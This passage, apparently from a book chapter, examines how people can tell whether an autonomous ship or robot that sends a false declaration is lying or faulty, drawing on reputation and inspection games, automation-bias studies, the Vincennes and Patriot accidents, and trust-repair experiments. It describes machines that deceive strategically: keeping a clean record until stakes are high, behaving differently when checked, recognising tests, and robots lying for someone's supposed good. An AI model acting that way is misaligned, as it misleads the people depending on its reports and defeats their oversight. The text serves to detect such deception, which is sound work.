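Looking for signs of guilt in a machine's manner doesn't work. Esposito and colleagues report that even in people, only a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils have proved particularly reliable signs of lying, and those are only tendencies. Machines show neither unless designers add them. Esposito and colleagues propose doing this so that a robot "leaks" its deceptions, but an adversary would leave the feature out. The content of people's statements is a better guide than their manner, especially when their accounts contradict each other or known facts. The same should hold for machines, and a pattern of false declarations can reveal more than any one of them.

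| Sign | Why it suggests deception | How a fault can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Errors favour the sender | Random faults should hurt the sender about as often as they help | A fault may always err in one direction, and an owner may be slow to repair one that helps |
| Errors cluster when stakes rise | A deceiver saves its credibility for lies that pay well | High stakes often come with heavy traffic, short distances and bad weather |
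| Errors vanish under observation | A lie is more costly when someone is checking | Crews clean and repair equipment before an inspection |
| The same false story recurs across independent channels | Faults in separate devices rarely agree | One mistake inside the machine can spread to everything it transmits |

An investigator can quantify some of these signs. Suppose that a ship made 12 false declarations in 1,000 encounters, 200 of which had high stakes. If the errors were unrelated to the stakes, two or three of the 12 should fall among those 200. Chance would put eight or more there only about six times in 10,000, so it is a poor explanation for such a cluster. Bad weather could still explain it, if it both raised the stakes and caused errors. The investigator should next compare encounters that were equally difficult but differed in what the sender could gain.

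To test whether errors vanish under observation, the investigator needs checks that the sender can't notice. Satellite images of tankers with falsified AIS positions are one example, because a crew can't easily tell when a satellite is taking a picture. If declarations are accurate during announced inspections but often false in covert checks made under similar conditions, maintenance is unlikely to explain the difference.

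If a ship's text, lights and planned route all indicate that it will pass astern of the officer's ship, but it crosses ahead, a broken transmitter can't be the cause. The ship may still have made an honest mistake, such as misjudging the officer's speed, which every channel would then repeat. Only its internal records can distinguish such a mistake from deception, by showing what course its planner held when it sent the message. If that course crossed the other ship's bow, the message contradicted the plan, but the investigator would still have to find out whether a fault had kept the ship broadcasting an old message.

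The operator can replay the encounter in a copy of the software and change only what the sender stands to gain, a test that nobody can run on a human suspect. A fault should still produce the false declaration, whereas a deceptive rule may not. The result isn't conclusive, because software that can recognise a test may behave differently in one.

### Why one incident rarely settles it

Faults are common and deliberate lies by machines are presumably rare, so a single false declaration is usually caused by a fault. Suppose that faults cause 50 times as many of the false messages ships send as deception does. Suppose also that deceptive messages always favour the sender, while false messages caused by faults do so half the time. Learning that a false message favours the sender then doubles the odds of deception, but the odds are still 25 to 1 that it was a fault.

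Ten such errors in a row are much stronger evidence of deception than one if a fault would produce independent errors, each equally likely to help or hurt the sender. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of deception. But if the fault is a badly calibrated speed sensor that always reads low, all ten errors would go the same way. Ten errors are then no better evidence than one, and the odds remain 25 to 1 in favour of a fault.

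More incidents help distinguish deception from malfunction only if they differ in relevant ways. A false message that stops when there is no longer anything to gain from it is stronger evidence of deception than a long run of identical false messages. The owner's response is also informative. An owner who learns of a fault and repairs it gives up any advantage it brought. One who leaves it in place for months, while it keeps misleading other ships to the owner's benefit, is exploiting it, even if it began as a malfunction.

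### What a clean record proves

A long record of true declarations may not resolve this uncertainty, because a deceiver also has a reason to build one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender can show its reliability only through its actions. It may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy has a reason to send accurate and useful information for a while, because this makes it credible. It lies when it would gain more from the lie than it could expect to gain by staying credible.

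Suppose an enemy expects its future credibility to be worth 10 units and would lose it if caught lying. It will tell the truth if lying would gain it 1 or 5 units, and lie if lying would gain it 20. When the stakes are small, friend and enemy both tell the truth, so a true declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand of them would not help the receiver tell friend from enemy.

If everyone knows that a sender is an enemy and knows which encounter will be the last, they expect a lie in that encounter. The sender then has no reputation to protect in the encounter before it or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. But in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) found in a related game that a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs is enough to make an early reputation worth building.

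A clean record is good evidence that a ship is not faulty. In another invented example, 90% of ships are sound and honest, 9% have a fault that makes one declaration in ten false, and 1% are enemies that lie only when the stakes are high. The officer has seen 30 low-stakes declarations from one ship, all true.

| | Before any record | After 30 true declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and honest | 90% | 98.5% |
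| Faulty | 9% | 0.4% |
| Enemy | 1% | 1.1% |
| Chance that the next high-stakes declaration is false | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The machine's record has nearly ruled out malfunction but has not made deception less likely, so almost all of the remaining danger comes from deception. In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) reach a similar result for human experts. When an expert always reports truthfully, the person taking the advice learns about the expert's ability but not about any bias. They learn about bias only if the expert sometimes misreports.

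The officer should therefore give most weight to declarations that were true when lying would have benefited the sender. She should also consider what the sender would lose if caught lying, since the owner of a single disposable craft may lie at the first opportunity. A software update can change how a ship behaves overnight, so after a major update the ship's record may describe the behavior of software it no longer runs, even though its name is the same.

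### How often to check

A receiver can also make lying unprofitable by checking some declarations at random. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose that autonomous ships declare their routes to a port authority. A false declaration gains the operator 1 unit if nobody checks it and costs 4 units if the authority catches it. If the authority checks a share q of all declarations, the operator's expected gain from a lie is

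(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

If telling the truth gains and costs nothing, a lie stops paying when q reaches 1/5. Random checks on at least 20% of declarations therefore remove the incentive to lie. At exactly 20% the operator breaks even, so the authority should go slightly higher. More generally,

share to check = gain ÷ [(gain + loss) × share of checked lies that the check catches]

The required share is sensitive to the assumptions.

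| Situation | Share of declarations to check |
|---|---|
| Gain 1, loss 4, and every check catches a lie | 20% |
| Checks catch only half of the lies | 40% |
| The gain from a lie rises to 16 | 80% |
| The authority can trace and fine only one caught sender in ten | 71% |
| Checks catch only one lie in ten | No share is enough |

The result in the third row has the same cause as Sobel's. If the authority checks 20% of declarations regardless of the stakes, an operator can tell the truth on ordinary days and lie on the day when the gain is 16. The authority should check more often as the stakes rise, and check every declaration on which lives depend.

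The authority also has to keep checking when it finds no lies. If a check costs it 1 unit and catching a lie saves it 10, checking loses money when fewer than 10% of declarations are false. An authority following this reasoning will stop checking once lying has stopped, which will make lying worthwhile again. Unless the authority commits in advance to a rate of checking, the only equilibrium is for it to check 20% of declarations and for 10% of all declarations to be false. A heavier fine would let it check less often, but 10% of declarations would still be false, because that share depends on the authority's own costs and savings.

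The calculation also assumes that the sender responds to incentives. A faulty sensor doesn't, and a learned system does only if its training took the penalty into account or its operator changes the software to avoid fines. The machine must also be unable to predict the checks. If it can recognise a check from an unusual request or a nearby patrol boat, it can send true declarations then and false ones at other times.

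Identical software makes lies easier to catch. If 100 ships run the same program and each makes one false declaration, checking 1% of declarations gives a 63% chance of catching at least one. The authority can then examine the program the ships share.

If false declarations become rarer after the authority announces more checks, the operators could probably have prevented some of them, which were either lies or faults that nobody had bothered to repair. Those that continue at the same rate are more likely to be genuine malfunctions.

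### Deception for someone's good

Some researchers want robots to be able to deceive people for those people's own benefit. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot may need to calm a panicking victim or win their cooperation. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* discusses similar deception of patients with dementia, without taking a side, and notes that researchers had no guidelines on the subject. According to Danaher, Isaac and Bridewell go further, arguing that people admire someone who lies to protect the innocent and that white lies help people get along, so a robot that could never deceive would be worse both ethically and socially.

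Public opinion gives them some support. Danaher cites studies in which people judged robots more by the consequences of their actions than they judged humans, though these studies used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. But when Rosero and colleagues tested Danaher's three types of lie in medical, cleaning and retail settings, acceptance depended on the type, according to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024).

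One objection to letting robots lie, based on team trust, is that it also makes their true messages less informative. Suppose a rescue robot reports "the building is stable" for 95% of stable buildings and, by mistake, for 5% of unstable ones, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 19. Now suppose its designers allow it, to prevent panic, to give the same report in half of the cases in which it would otherwise have warned people. It then reports "stable" for 97.5% of stable buildings and 52.5% of unstable ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. Rescuers who know about the permission can hardly use the report any more. Those who don't know may walk into a building that the robot has found to be unsafe.

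Isaac and Bridewell could answer that the robot should reassure only the victim and tell the rescuers the truth on a separate channel. This would protect the rescuers as long as nobody repeats to them what the robot told the victim. But victims make decisions too, such as whether to crawl towards an exit, and a comforting lie could get them killed. The argument for benevolent deception therefore seems strongest when the person has no decision that depends on the truth, which is rarely the case when a machine declares its intentions.

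Danaher also argues from loyalty. When a robot has become someone's companion or carer, he regards hidden state deception against that person's interests as a form of betrayal that a general appeal to the greater good can't easily excuse. The same loyalty may lead people to expect their robot to deceive outsiders on their behalf. A crew might want its ship to be truthful with them but to withhold information from strangers, or even lie to them. The officer is one of those strangers, so the ship's honesty towards its crew is little evidence that it will be honest with her.

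## How teams check a machine's claims under time pressure

An investigator can take weeks to decide whether a machine's false declaration was a lie or a fault, but the people who have to act on the declaration may have only a minute. They often work together, so a second person can catch a false claim that the first would have missed. They can also repeat a claim to each other until it sounds confirmed.

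### Who receives, who checks and who acts

In a well-organised team, one person receives the machine's claim, another has evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and a third has the authority to act. Anyone with doubts also needs a way to reach the person with authority in time. On the crossing ship, the officer reads the text message, a lookout watches the other ship's lights, and the captain can overrule the officer. If the lookout notices that the lights stay on the same bearing, this helps only if he tells the officer and she knows that he saw it himself rather than on her radar.

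In a large command team, the person with the authority to act often sees little of the evidence directly. Instead, they hear summaries, which tend to lose their caveats as people pass them along.

### Errors of omission and commission

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automated aid hasn't detected it. The officer would do this if she overlooked a fishing boat because her collision alarm didn't sound. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's instruction without checking other information, or even though that information contradicts it. An example would be the officer holding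 course because of the text, although her radar showed the ships on course to collide.

Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch and points on a map to report. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

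Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Because they underestimated it, too much trust doesn't explain why they relied on it when it was wrong. They failed to distinguish when it was right from when it was wrong.

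The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Judging from the group averages, students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer of the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid.

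Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make commission errors (following a machine's wrong instruction) and omission errors (missing a problem the machine didn't flag). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction reminds a trained person to check, while an alarm that fails to sound doesn't.

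### Following a robot through smoke

Even people who have just watched a machine fail may follow it in an emergency. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot labelled as an emergency guide lead volunteers to a meeting room. In the main experiment, the robot took 13 people there directly. It led the other 13 into the wrong room and drove in circles before taking them to the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back. All 26 people followed it instead of leaving through the marked door they had come in by.

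The researchers tested worse robot failures on 16 more volunteers in small groups. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come. Georgia Tech, where the team worked, suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In the team's earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

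Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. If 80% of people would follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about one time in 18. So the experiment shows that most people in this situation follow the robot, but not that nearly everyone does. Because both groups had a robot, the comparison can't show how many people would have chosen the back exit without one. Following the robot wasn't obviously foolish either. A robot that is bad at finding a meeting room may still be able to find the exits, and volunteers in a university study could reasonably assume that somebody was supervising it.

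*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that some studies stress how a robot's performance raises or lowers trust, while others find that people quickly come to overtrust automated systems. Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* No robot works perfectly, and a robot can report only the malfunctions it detects, so people around it will still need some other way to check.

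### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the seven minutes from take-off to impact using crew testimony and recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

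The crew's belief that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them began with one reading. About three minutes after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor saw a military transponder code that the crew associated with F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console, but his equipment was still set to receive replies from the area around the airport, and the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The equipment may therefore have worked correctly, and the supervisor may have matched its reading to the wrong aircraft.

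He reported a "possible F-14". Within about a minute, an operator had labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens, and the crew had told their superior commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching.

Evidence against this was available in the same room. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the type civilian aircraft use. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Captain Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS Sides saw an aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it was no threat.

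Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was within about 10 miles, which gave him more than a minute and a half longer to decide. During that time, however, the reports he received became less accurate. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

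The team failed to check the aircraft's altitude. The large screens couldn't show it, but Rogers's adviser on air threats could have seen it by glancing at his console. Without looking, he passed on the report that the aircraft was descending, and he said afterwards that he'd had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The ship's checks were also weaker because this experienced officer had been moved to the seat beside the captain and a less experienced one had taken his old post. His new role also made him responsible for radio reports, which left him less time to assess the aircraft himself.

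The crew relied too much on each other's accounts of the data from Aegis, so this was not a simple case of overtrust in a machine. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data themselves. Medical experts who advised the investigation called the coordinator's behaviour "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

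Memory can be distorted in a similar way. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in flight scenarios tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Several people on the Vincennes remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet when the missiles were fired or hit, but the airliner was above 12,000 feet and reached 7,800 only as it fell. The mistake spread beyond the ship when Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

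Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Crowe argued that they weren't critical, because the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

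Crowe's argument depends heavily on the aircraft's failure to answer the ship's warnings. But Fogarty thought that the pilot probably wasn't listening to the international distress frequency during the busy climb, and that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. If so, an airliner was almost as likely to stay silent as a hostile fighter, and the silence was only weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The superior commander's agreement was no better as evidence, because he knew only what the ship had told him.

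### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

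The crew checked using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio challenge, and got no reply. But the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying something as a hostile missile, so the crew were partly counting the same evidence twice. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit.

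A simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used could have provided more evidence, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The RAF's Board of Inquiry considered this a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering that challenge too.

A view of the wider airspace would have given the crew a more independent check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working if they had had a better picture of the airspace.

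The crew could also have checked the classification by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

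The crew made something close to a commission error, but it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring contrary evidence, because they had very little of it and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The people who sent the battery into action without its own link to headquarters had removed an important check before the crew saw the Tornado.

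### When a second person helps

On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report that the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. If they didn't, their agreement was much weaker evidence that the report was correct.

Suppose that each member of a two-person team catches 80% of false claims, and that the team rejects a claim if either of them objects. (All the numbers in this section are invented.) If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both miss is

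0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If two people read the same faulty display, the second may miss every false claim that the first misses. The team then misses 20% of false claims, the same as one person alone. As with two instruments, the team's miss rate depends on how often the second person misses a claim that the first has missed. If that happens half the time, the team misses 10%.

| Arrangement | Misses per 1,000 false claims |
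|---|---|
| One person who catches 80% | 200 |
| Two such people with independent errors | 40 |
| Two such people who miss the same claims | 200 |
| One who catches 80% and one with an independent source who catches 60% | 80 |
| Two people with independent errors who each relax and catch only 55% | about 200 |
| Two people with independent errors who each catch 80%, but both must object | 360 |

A less skilled person with a separate source can be more useful as a second checker than an expert looking at the same screen. How the team combines their opinions matters just as much. A team that rejects a claim only when both people object does worse than either of them alone. The pair also lose their whole advantage if each person makes less effort because the other is checking. Either shared mistakes or reduced effort could explain why crews did no better than individuals in the experiment by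 Skitka and colleagues.

Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and their errors are independent, a team that acts on either objection will reject almost 10% of true claims. That increase is worthwhile in the officer's crossing, but might not be in the warehouse.

### A procedure for the crossing

Before the watch begins, the officer and her captain should agree on how sure she must be before relying on a declaration, and on the distance at which she will stop waiting. The crew of the Vincennes planned to fire at a set distance, but apparently had not agreed on what observation would make them hold fire. The case for agreeing on such thresholds beforehand comes from decision theory and experience; the experiments on automation bias described here didn't test it.

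The officer should then assign one person to a source that the other ship doesn't control. The lookout could take compass bearings of the other ship's lights by eye, without looking at AIS, and report them before she tells him what she expects. He should do this every few minutes whether or not an alarm sounds, because people make omission errors when nothing prompts them to check. Crowe made a related recommendation after the Vincennes incident, that air-warfare officers should confirm or refute important reports, particularly any that change the situation just before the captain fires.

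Experiments only indirectly support checking a machine's claim against a separate source. They show that adding a second person isn't enough and that training can reduce commission errors, but the evidence that a separate source helps comes from arithmetic and from accidents.

While the lookout is checking, the officer should choose an action she can reverse. She has to hold course at first, but she can call the captain, put a helmsman on the wheel and have the engines ready to slow down. The Tornado case supports delaying when the situation allows it, though a single accident is limited evidence. Rogers's delay suggests that extra time helps only if someone uses it to check independent evidence.

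The watch officer should say aloud what would disprove the claim. She might say, "If it's passing astern, its bearing will move aft in the next three minutes. If it doesn't, I'm turning to starboard." The lookout then knows which observation matters and can speak up without seeming to challenge her judgement. If he does, she should answer with evidence rather than just raising a hand.

Some research on flight crews supports speaking plans aloud. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes a finding that captains whose crews made fewer errors voiced more plans, and asked for and used more information. This is a correlation, and good captains may simply talk more. The finding also concerns plans in general, so the specific advice to say what would count as disproof rests mainly on reasoning and practice.

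Telling everyone to be careful is probably a poor substitute for assigning specific checks. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the same data, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Giving a lookout a particular bearing to take and a time to report it at least doesn't depend on how accountable he feels.

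## Correcting trust after a false declaration, and measuring the result

Suppose the ship that declared it would pass astern of the officer's vessel crossed ahead instead, and the officer got clear in time. She will meet that ship again next week, and how far she should believe its next message depends mainly on why the last one was false.

### How far trust should fall

In this invented example, the ship had made 40 true declarations before the false one. A simple way to turn such a record into a forecast is to start by treating every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a Beta(1,1) prior. The chance that the next declaration is true is then

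(true declarations so far + 1) ÷ (all declarations so far + 2)

After 40 true declarations, the estimated probability that a ship's next declaration is true is 41/42, or 97.6%. If the ship then makes one false declaration, and it was an honest, isolated mistake, the estimate falls to 41/43, or 95.3%. The drop is small because one error in 41 declarations is weak evidence that a ship is unreliable.

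Even a small fall can affect decisions. The odds drop from 41:1 to 20.5:1, and the officer needs 50:1 to hold course. The ship now needs 59 more true declarations to reach her threshold, up from nine before the error. The warehouse worker, whose threshold was only 83%, could carry on as before.

The formula assumes that the ship's reliability stays the same and that one error doesn't make another more likely. A lasting fault breaks both assumptions. If the ship's speed sensor failed last week, the ship made its 40 true declarations while the sensor still worked, so they are little help in judging the next one until somebody repairs the sensor.

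If the falsehood was deliberate, the count no longer predicts the next case, so the officer should count only the encounters in which a lie would have benefited the sender. If the false declaration was the only such encounter, the formula gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33%. That figure rests on a single case and mostly reflects the starting assumption, but it is a better guide to the next high-stakes encounter than 95.3%.

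She may not know whether the ship lied. If the odds are 25 to 1 that the false declaration was an isolated error, she can weight the two estimates by those odds, which gives about 93%.

People seem to make a similar distinction. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) describe psychological research showing that people give more weight to good news when judging competence and to bad news when judging integrity. For example, a mathematician who has solved a hard problem can get a sum wrong without losing her reputation for competence, but a student who cheats on one exam is remembered as having cheated.

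People judge robots similarly. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which violations of integrity did more damage to moral trust, while failures of competence affected trust in performance. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that moral trust fell after a robot's violation, while trust in its performance did not change significantly. However, technical problems left usable data from only 14 people, and the p-value for trust in performance was 0.07, so it may have fallen too.

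### Repair after ordinary mistakes

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for whatever a robot does to win back trust after a violation. They have mostly compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises.

In *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), 100 people worked online with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes and participants checked the serial numbers. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each mistake the robot used one of the four strategies or, in a fifth group, stayed silent. The average fall in trust did not differ significantly between the groups after any mistake. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, and the result after the first mistake was close to significant (p = 0.063). After the second mistake, promises worked better on people who had said beforehand that they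 liked the idea of working with robots.

The content of the messages may explain why they had so little effect. The explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number", repeated what participants had just read. The robot promised to do better next time but kept making mistakes at the same rate. A promise is a declared intention, so it can also be false. According to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

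*Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021), a preliminary report on the same task, compared the four strategies in 164 people. After three mistakes, ratings of the robot's ability did not differ significantly between strategies. Ratings of its integrity and benevolence did, with integrity highest after explanations and benevolence highest after promises. No group had a robot that stayed silent after its mistakes, so the experiment shows only how the strategies compare with each other. The result for ability seems sensible, because nothing the robot said was evidence that it would fetch the right box next time.

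People lose patience with a robot that keeps making mistakes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to try again after one failure but only 63% after two. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that no strategy fully restored a robot's perceived ability or integrity after three violations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that trust may not have had time to recover because the robot kept failing. Incomplete recovery may also simply be the right response, since a robot that brings the wrong box three times in ten doesn't deserve full trust.

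### Repair after broken promises and lies

Sebo and colleagues had 82 people each play ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the other player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it. In half the games Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and in the other half it celebrated. After the round it either apologised or denied having done it.

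In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return. Freezing earned players an average of 58 points, compared with 90 for the alternative, so retaliating usually meant a lower score. The table shows the share who froze Echo at this first opportunity.

| What Echo said on breaking its promise | Then apologised | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | 14% | 29% |
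| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | 30% | 60% |

The trust ratings people gave in a questionnaire after the game did not follow the same pattern as their retaliation. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.54 after the wrong button and an apology, 2.73 after the wrong button and a denial, and 2.88 after the celebration and an apology. People who had heard a celebration and then a denial had retaliated far more than the others, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from any other group's. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people froze Echo as an immediate reaction but answered the questionnaire after calmer reflection. By the later rounds, the difference in retaliation between the wrong-button and celebration groups had also disappeared.

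In an earlier experiment by Kim and others (2004), participants judged a job candidate accused of filing a false tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. Trust ratings in the robot game followed the same pattern, but the advantage of denying a deliberate violation was not statistically significant. Judging by the retaliation figures, people would be angrier at a robot that celebrates its betrayal and then denies it. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf also found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation after both types of violation.

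Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested apologies for a lie in *Lying About Lying*, with 341 people online and 20 in person. Participants in a driving simulation were rushing a friend to hospital when a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead to make them slow down. After they learned there had been no police, the robot gave one of several responses. None fully restored trust. A bare "I'm sorry", with no admission of deception, did best, probably because people thought the robot was apologising for a technical error. Among the responses that admitted the deception, the one that explained the reason for it did best.

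Findings on trust repair conflict. Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three earlier robot studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they had no effect and one in which they made things worse. Results for denials and explanations were also mixed. Some of the conflict probably comes from treating different violations alike. Some may come from how trust was measured, since Echo's apologies and denials would rank differently by retaliation than by questionnaire. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, conclude that no strategy has proved superior and that researchers need to learn more about timing.

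### When repair makes things worse

In most of these experiments, a repair counts as successful if trust goes up. But if trust had fallen to roughly the right level, raising it again makes people easier to mislead.

In the experiment with Echo, for example, the researchers had programmed the robot to break its promise in every game, so its excuse, "I pushed the wrong button", was false. Yet the people who heard this excuse with an apology retaliated least and gave the highest average rating of the three reported above. After the celebration, an apology made people surer that Echo had lied than a denial did (6.50 out of 7, against 5.05). The admission made their beliefs more accurate but gained Echo no trust. Sebo and colleagues warn designers about repairs of this kind, partly because they mislead people about what the robot can do and intends. They add that people caught in a false denial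 are trusted less than if they had apologized.

An apology should not change the officer's estimate if a faulty ship and a sound one would send the same one. A successful test after a repair is much better evidence. A binding commitment to pay compensation for every future false declaration is also much better evidence, because it costs more to an operator who expects to make many of them. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf included compensation among their strategies, but compensation after the event is weaker evidence than a binding commitment made in advance.

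Explanations can help if they tell people which declarations to doubt. Suppose the officer learns that rain interferes with the ship's sensors, and that six of its 41 declarations came in rain, including the false one. With the same formula, she should now put the chance of a true declaration at 75% in rain and 97.3% in clear weather, instead of 95.3% in both. She can now discriminate somewhat between more and less reliable declarations. She should still check that rain was the real cause, because an operator could use rain as an excuse for a lie.

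Trust repair can still be useful, because some people overreact to a false declaration. A crew that ignores a reliable ship after one mistake is disregarding the evidence of 40 true declarations, and helping them trust it again would improve their calibration. The experimenter has to know how reliable the machine is before calling a rise in trust a success or a failure.

### Enough trust for the task

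Webb and Hunt propose that teams working with robots in search and rescue and other dangerous work should aim for sufficient trust instead of as much as possible. They call this "satisficing". How much trust is sufficient depends on the situation. A firefighter might let a slow robot map an empty building but want to control a drone flying near civilians.

The framework gives the team three options when people's trust in the robot doesn't match what the task requires. The team can raise trust, lower it by warning people that the robot may not be able to do a task, or reduce the trust required by giving a person more control. Before the mission, the team agrees on when the robot should hand over decisions. During the mission, software estimates trust from people's behaviour. Afterwards, the team compares those estimates with the logs and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently.

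The third response fits the officer's problem well. She needed 98% confidence because believing a false declaration would mean a loss of 100 units, and needless doubt a loss of only 2. If she slows down early enough that believing a false declaration would mean a loss of only 20 units, and the loss from needless doubt stays at 2, the threshold falls to 91%. The ship's 93% is then enough, even though she trusts it no more than before.

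The first response carries a risk, however. The framework would let a robot detect when people's trust is falling and start to repair it. If the target level of trust is based on the mission's needs, the robot could raise trust above what its reliability warrants. Webb and Hunt discuss overtrust and propose dampening trust as the remedy. But a team would need a separate estimate of the robot's reliability to know whether to repair or dampen trust, and measuring people's trust doesn't provide one. Webb and Hunt's chapter outlines the framework but does not test it as a whole.

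### What questionnaires and behaviour measure

Questionnaires are easy to give before and after a mission, and Webb and Hunt use them for a baseline. They don't use them during dangerous missions, when nobody has time to answer. A bigger problem is that the scores, like the ratings of car displays, can't show whether trust has fallen far enough. The wording also matters, since some respondents ruled out "truthful" as a description of any robot.

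Kalluri defines calibration error as the gap between trust and actual capability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. This works in a simulation, where the programmer sets both scales. A researcher studying people would do better to ask them how many of the next 100 declarations they expect to be true. An officer who says 80 about a ship whose true figure is 95 has a calibration error of 15 points. The researcher could also ask the officer before each encounter for the probability that the declaration is true, then check whether about 90% of the declarations rated at 90% were true.

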